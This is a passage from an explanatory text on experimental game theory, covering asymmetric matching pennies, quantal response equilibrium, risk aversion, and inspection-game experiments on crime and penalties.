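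Another weakness of the imitator is that it gives old observations as much weight as new ones. In *Expected Payoff Analysis of Dynamic Mixed Strategies in an Adversarial Domain*, Villacorta and Pelta let the actor switch between mixes at chosen moments. After a switch, the imitator keeps guessing responses that the actor now uses less often, and the actor can earn more than with the best fixed mix. An observer who gave recent rounds more weight would catch up faster.

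## Do people change their strategies as the theory predicts?

When Row's prize in a cyclic game grows, equilibrium theory predicts that Column will change strategy and Row will not. Experimenters can test this by changing one number in a payoff table and watching what both players do. They often use versions of matching pennies:

| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays up** | X, 0 | 0, 1 |
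| **Row plays down** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

In equilibrium, each player's probabilities make the other player indifferent between moves. Row therefore plays up half the time, whatever X is, and Column plays right with probability X/(X + 1), which is 50% if X is 1, 80% if X is 4 and 90% if X is 9.

Jack Ochs tested these three values of X in a 1995 experiment, which Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002) reanalysed in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*. Sixteen people played each version for 56 to 64 rounds, with randomly chosen partners and fixed roles. When X was 1, both sides chose each action about half the time. But the larger X was, the more often people in Row's role played up. This is an own-payoff effect, meaning that a change in a player's own payoffs changes that player's behaviour. In equilibrium, X should not affect how often Row plays up.

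McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber (2000), in *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games*, ran similar games for cash. In two of them, the ordinary prize was 10 cents and Row's big prize was 40 or 90 cents. Averaged over sessions, the results were:

| Row's big prize | Row plays up: equilibrium | Row plays up: observed | Column plays right: equilibrium | Column plays right: observed |
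|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cents | 50% | 55% | 80% | 68% |
| 90 cents | 50% | 64% | 90% | 77% |

Column reacted to Row's prize in the predicted direction, but less strongly than predicted. The theory predicted that Row would not react at all. The evidence on Row's play is better for the larger prize, where Row chose up between 61% and 68% of the time in all six sessions. In the only two sessions with the smaller prize, the figures were 46% and 64%.

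The effect was much larger when people played only once. Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt reported in 2001 on a game with this structure:

| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays up** | 32, 4 | 4, 8 |
| **Row plays down** | 4, 8 | 8, 4 |

Row should again play up half the time, but 96% of the people in Row's role played up. When Goeree and Holt cut Row's payoff of 32 to 4.4, making 8 Row's highest payoff, 92% played down. People in Column's role mostly predicted this and chose the best response.

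### A different result in China

*Revisiting the Asymmetric Matching Pennies Contradiction in China* (Leng and colleagues, 2023) reports on sessions held at Tsinghua University in 2012. Subjects played each of the same two games for 50 rounds with changing partners.

| Row's top-left payoff | Row plays up: equilibrium | Goeree and Holt, played once | Tsinghua, 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 50% | 96% | 53% |
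| 4.4 | 50% | 8% | 40% |

In the first game, Row's average was statistically indistinguishable from equilibrium. Repetition can't fully explain this, since Ochs also had people play many rounds, as did McKelvey and colleagues, and both still found own-payoff effects. Leng and colleagues suggest that people from collectivist cultures may be better at taking another person's perspective, which a player must do to find an equilibrium. But they didn't run the experiment anywhere else for comparison. Their subjects were also unusual in that all of them had heard of game theory and 32% had taken a course in it. Row players who had taken a course came somewhat closer to equilibrium. Neither culture nor coursework explains an earlier finding that chimpanzees play closer to equilibrium in such games than humans do.

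The match also held only on average. Individual Row players differed widely, and most were not close to 50%. This fits Osborne's second interpretation of a mixed strategy, as a description of a population, better than the idea that each person randomises correctly.

Column players were further from equilibrium. In the first game they played right 73% of the time instead of 87.5%, although in one session they moved towards equilibrium by about a quarter of a percentage point per round. Because Column played right too rarely, Row's near-perfect equilibrium play was not a best response. Up earned an average of 11.4 and down only 6.9, while Row's mixture earned 9.3. Row players would therefore have done better by playing up more often, which is the own-payoff effect that they didn't show.

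### Quantal response equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, a player who gains even slightly more from one action always takes it. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey dropped this assumption in 1995. In their quantal response equilibrium, players choose better actions more often but don't always choose the best one, and each player correctly anticipates how often the other chooses each action.

The usual version has a logit formula. If x and y have expected payoffs uₓ and u_y, the player chooses x with probability

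P(x) = e^(λuₓ) / (e^(λuₓ) + e^(λu_y)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(uₓ − u_y))).

λ measures how sensitive the player is to payoffs. At λ = 0, the player chooses each strategy with equal probability. As λ grows, the choice approaches a best response and the equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium. When λ is positive, mistakes that lower the player's payoff slightly are more common than mistakes that lower it a lot.

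Take matching pennies with X = 9, and let λ be 2 for both players. The Nash equilibrium no longer works, because a Column who is indifferent now plays left and right equally often, not right 90% of the time. Instead, play settles where Row plays up 86% of the time and Column plays right 81% of the time:

1. Given Column's choices, up brings Row 9 × 0.19 = 1.71 and down brings 0.81.
2. The difference is 0.90, so Row plays up with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1.8)) = 0.86.
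3. Given Row's choices, right brings Column 0.86 and left brings 0.14.
4. The difference is 0.72, so Column plays right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1.44)) = 0.81.

The own-payoff effect arises because Column will play right more than half the time only if right is the better choice, which requires Row to play up more than half the time. If X falls to 4 and λ stays at 2, Row plays up 72% of the time and Column plays right 71% of the time, so both react to Row's prize.

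The model correctly predicts the direction of the change but overstates its size. With the 90-cent prize, people in Row's role played up 64% of the time, not the predicted 86%. Changing λ can't make the model match both roles, because the values that give 64% for Row predict that Column plays right either 51% or 89% of the time, and people in Column's role did so 77% of the time.

Small mistakes can also build on each other and move play far from equilibrium. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, describe an experiment in which two firms each choose a price between 60 and 160. The lower-priced firm sells one unit at its own price. The higher-priced firm has to match that price and sells only a fraction α of a unit. Each firm wants to undercut the other slightly, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to charge 60, whatever α is. The average price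 was 68 when α was 0.2 and 121 when α was 0.8.

The reason is that a firm loses less by charging too much when α is high. If the other firm charges 100, a price of 99 earns 99, while a price above 100 earns 20 when α is 0.2 and 80 when α is 0.8. Firms therefore overprice more often when α is 0.8, and when one firm's price is high, the other has less reason to keep its own low. With a value of λ from an earlier experiment, the model predicted average prices of 78 when α is 0.2 and 128 when α is 0.8.

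### Money is not the same as payoff

The numbers in these experiments are amounts of money or chances of winning money, but equilibrium theory uses von Neumann–Morgenstern payoffs. So a failed prediction could mean that people don't play equilibrium strategies, or that the experimenter wrote down the wrong payoffs.

Risk aversion is the obvious possible explanation. Goeree and colleagues set the payoff from x cents to x^(1−r), where a higher r means more risk aversion, and combined this with the logit formula. They estimated r at 0.42 for Ochs's games, 0.43 for those of McKelvey and colleagues, and 0.44 for their own new game. When r is 0.43, 90 cents is worth about 3.5 times as much as 10 cents, instead of nine times.

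That is enough to account for Column's behaviour without any mistakes. If the big prize is worth 3.5, Row is indifferent when Column plays right 78% of the time, and the observed figure was 77%. For the 40-cent prize, the prediction is 69% and the observed figure was 68%. (The estimate of r comes partly from these same games, so the fit should be good, but it didn't have to be this good.)

However, risk aversion can't explain what Row does. Column wins either nothing or a fixed prize, and with only two possible amounts, Column's attitude to risk makes no difference, so Row's predicted frequency stays at exactly 50%. The model predicts an own-payoff effect only if it also includes mistakes.

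To separate the two, Goeree and colleagues designed a game in which each player has a safe action and a risky one:

| | Column plays left (safe) | Column plays right (risky) |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays up (safe)** | 200, 160 | 160, 10 |
| **Row plays down (risky)** | 370, 200 | 10, 370 |

If the players care only about expected money, Column should play right 53% of the time, and mistakes can't lower this below 50%. If Column played right less than half the time, down would be better for Row, so Row would play up less than half the time. Right would then be better for Column, who would play it more than half the time, contradicting the assumption.

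In six sessions with 10 to 12 people each, Column played right only 35% of the time, and less than half the time in every session. The same people also chose between safe and risky lotteries with the same amounts of money. Their lottery choices gave an estimate of about 0.3 for r, the measure of risk aversion, and with that value the model predicted their play in the game closely. This is better evidence for the model than choosing r to fit the game data, because the estimate came from a task with no opponent.

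It is less certain that risk aversion is the cause. Ochs paid his subjects in lottery tickets, which is supposed to make people indifferent to risk, yet the estimate of r for them was almost the same as for the others. Friedman and Ward (2019), in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, also paid in chances of winning a prize and found that subjects gave large payoffs too little weight. The payment method may not work, or people may discount large numbers for some other reason.

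Players may also care about each other's money. Leng and colleagues explain their results with spite, which they model by subtracting α times the other player's payoff from each player's own. In the game with the prize of 32, a spiteful Column dislikes letting Row win the 32, so Column is less willing to play left. Without mistakes, Column is indifferent when Row plays up with probability (4 + 4α)/(8 + 32α), which falls from 1/2 without spite to 1/3 if α is 0.2. Mistakes lead Row to play up more often, so they can roughly cancel the effect of spite and leave Row near 50%. Altruism has the opposite effect from spite and fits what Goeree and Holt found.

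This explanation seems strained. To fit the Tsinghua results, α must be 0.2 in the game with a top-left payoff of 4.4 and 1.2 in the game where that payoff is 32. A person with an α of 1.2 cares more about the opponent losing a coin than about winning one themselves, and it is odd that the same people would be only a sixth as spiteful in the other game. Leng and colleagues suggest that a large asymmetry may bring out more spite, but say this needs further work.

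### Where quantal response equilibrium fails

Multiplying every payoff by four does not change a game's Nash equilibria. In the logit model, it has the same effect as multiplying λ by four, so people should make fewer mistakes. McKelvey and colleagues tested this by raising a game's prizes from 90 and 10 cents to 360 and 40 cents. If λ is 2 for the smaller stakes, with payoffs measured in units of ten cents, Row should go from playing up 86% of the time to 63%, and Column from playing right 81% of the time to 89%. Row actually went from 64% to 59% and Column from 77% to 75%, which gives little support to the predicted effect of larger payoffs.

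One group of researchers found that the model fits significantly better if it allows people to differ from one another. Goeree and colleagues think adding risk aversion is enough, because higher stakes make players more careful but also change how they weigh the risks, and these effects can offset each other. Both changes add an assumption to the original model.

A more basic problem is that quantal response equilibrium allows people to choose badly but assumes that they know how often the opponent chooses each action. Friedman and Ward asked subjects what they expected the opponent to do in matching pennies games with six different values for Row's prize. The subjects played the games without learning the results.

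Row's beliefs about Column were only slightly too close to 50%, but Column's beliefs about Row were far too extreme. Column expected Row to play up overwhelmingly when the prize for up was large, and down overwhelmingly when that prize was small, while Row actually stayed fairly close to 50% throughout. So the people in Column's role greatly overestimated the own-payoff effect.

Friedman and Ward think the role itself is responsible. Row has an obvious temptation, and so has to consider whether Column will anticipate it. Column's payoffs offer no such temptation. Although the experimenters assigned roles at random, the Row players also reasoned more steps ahead in other games, which were the same for both roles. Mistakes in choosing did more to explain Row's behavior, and errors in belief did more to explain Column's.

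A third complaint, made by Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok in 2008, is that quantal response equilibrium can fit any behaviour in any game, so no result could refute it. This is true if errors can follow any pattern, including one that favours a particular action. Goeree and colleagues reply that nobody uses the theory that way. If errors are equally likely to favour either action, the theory predicts that in matching pennies with X = 9, Row plays up at least half the time and Column plays right between 50% and 90% of the time. With the logit formula and one λ for both players, the possible outcomes shrink to a single curve. Such predictions can be wrong. In the safe-and-risky game, Column's 35% was outside the range that mistakes alone allow.

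### Experiments with theft and inspection

Tsebelis's claim that penalties don't affect crime is a prediction that changing people's own payoffs won't change their behavior, so we should expect it to fail in the same way. Rauhut and Junker tested it at the University of Leipzig with 196 subjects, who made 5,880 decisions.

The subjects first earned money in a quiz. Half then became citizens and half inspectors. In each of 30 rounds, the computer grouped two citizens with two inspectors. Each citizen could steal from the other, in which case the thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10, and each inspector could pay to check one of the citizens. A victim's loss doesn't depend on their own choice, so the equilibrium is the same as in the two-person inspection game. The penalty was 6 points for 15 rounds and 25 points for the other 15. The first experiment began with the low penalty and the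 second with the high one.

The observed figures are ranges that contain the middle half of the 15 round averages:

| | Equilibrium | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Thefts, penalty 6** | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
| **Thefts, penalty 25** | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
| **Inspections, penalty 6** | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| **Inspections, penalty 25** | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

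The higher penalty reduced both thefts and inspections. Tsebelis predicted the drop in inspections, but it was far too small to cancel the penalty's deterrent effect. In the first experiment, inspectors checked roughly half the time under the low penalty, so a theft gained the thief about 5 − 3 = 2 points on average. Under the high penalty, they checked about 35% of the time and a theft lost the thief nearly 4 points on average, so citizens were right to steal less.

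They were still far from calculating perfectly, since a third or more of them stole anyway. Rauhut and Junker simulated citizens who estimate the inspection rate, and inspectors who estimate the theft rate, from their own past rounds. Without errors, the simulated theft rate averaged 50% under both penalties, as in equilibrium. Adding errors to these estimates did not reproduce the experimental results. The simulation came close only when each decision was about half calculation and half chance. They conclude in their title that punishment deters crime because people's strategic decision-making is limited.

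*Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) describes the same pattern and adds that people learned slowly. It also has 196 subjects, probably the same ones, so it shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

The theory also predicts that rewarding inspectors reduces crime without increasing inspections. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, tested this with 200 subjects. Larger rewards reduced theft but also increased inspections.

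| Change | Thefts: predicted | Thefts: observed | Inspections: predicted | Inspections: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher penalty | no change | fewer | fewer | fewer, by less than predicted |
| Higher reward for inspectors | fewer | fewer | no change | more |

In both experiments, changing one side's payoffs changed the other side's choices, as the theory predicts, but it also changed the first side's own choices, which the theory does not predict. Higher penalties deterred offenders, as Becker argued, and also reduced inspections, as Tsebelis argued. A government that relied on only one of these arguments when deciding whether to raise penalties would have overlooked the other effect.

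### Enforcers who choose the penalty

In these experiments, the experimenter set the penalty. In *Opening the Black Box*, Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026) studied whether it matters who sets it. Their 675 subjects were in groups of three. One member of each group could take 1,500 points intended for the German Red Cross. If caught, that member lost the 1,500 points and a further 100 to 1,900 as a penalty. An enforcer chose the probability of detection, from 25% to 85%, and higher probabilities cost more. The potential taker knew the penalty but not the probability.

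In some groups the enforcer also chose the penalty, while in others a third person chose it or the computer drew it at random. When a person had chosen the penalty, enforcers monitored more at higher penalties, which is the opposite of what happens in the inspection game. They didn't do this when the computer had drawn the penalty.

The two results are compatible because the games are different. Enforcers in this experiment earned nothing by catching anyone, so a selfish enforcer would always have picked the cheapest level, 25%. Those who paid for more must have cared about the charity or about punishing the taker. A higher penalty gives them a reason to choose less detection, because fewer people take the money, and a reason to choose more, because each detection brings a heavier punishment. An inspector in Leipzig also had 30 rounds to notice that thefts were becoming rarer, while the enforcer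 chose once and never found out what the taker expected. The enforcer also set a probability directly, so choosing an intermediate level didn't require anyone to be indifferent.

The evidence at high penalties is limited. People had to spend points to set a penalty, and most chose a low one. A person set the penalty in 151 groups, and only 27 of those groups had a penalty of 1,300 or more.

Potential takers did not notice the link. Friehe and colleagues asked each of them to guess the probability of detection for every possible penalty, and paid for correct guesses. On average the guesses hardly changed with the penalty, but only 20% of takers expected the penalty to make no difference. Another 34% expected more monitoring at higher penalties, 33% expected less, and the rest showed no pattern.

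People still took the money less often when the penalty was higher, which makes sense if the risk of detection is fixed. Under the random draw, where penalties were higher on average, 34% took it, compared with 58% when a third person set the penalty and 54% when the enforcer did. After accounting for the size of the penalty, who set it made no clear difference. In an equilibrium of the inspection game, citizens know exactly how often inspectors check, so they know that a higher penalty comes with fewer checks. These takers did not know how often they would be checked, and responded to the penalty they could see.

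### Prediction and advice

Equilibrium most reliably predicts how players respond to a change in their opponent's payoffs, though they usually adjust less than it predicts. The prediction that players won't respond to changes in their own payoffs failed in most of these experiments. The Tsinghua result is a real exception, but it has several possible explanations and isn't enough to forecast how a particular group will behave. A new fine would therefore probably reduce offences and also reduce inspections somewhat.

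None of this makes the own-payoff effect a mistake. Suppose that you are about to play matching pennies with a 90-cent prize against somebody from the experiments of McKelvey and colleagues, who on average played right 77% of the time:

| Row's strategy | Row plays up | Expected cents |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 10% | 9.0 |
| Equilibrium | 50% | 14.1 |
| What people did | 64% | 15.9 |
| Best response | 100% | 20.4 |

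The equilibrium strategy earns less here than untrained people's choices did, and much less than always going for the big prize. The mathematics is correct, but the equilibrium strategy is a best response to a Column who plays right 90% of the time, and this Column doesn't. A player with good data on how opponents behave should therefore base their strategy on that data.

Always playing Up is safe only if the opponent can't predict it. Most subjects in these experiments met a new partner every round, which is when a player can most safely exploit how opponents play on average.
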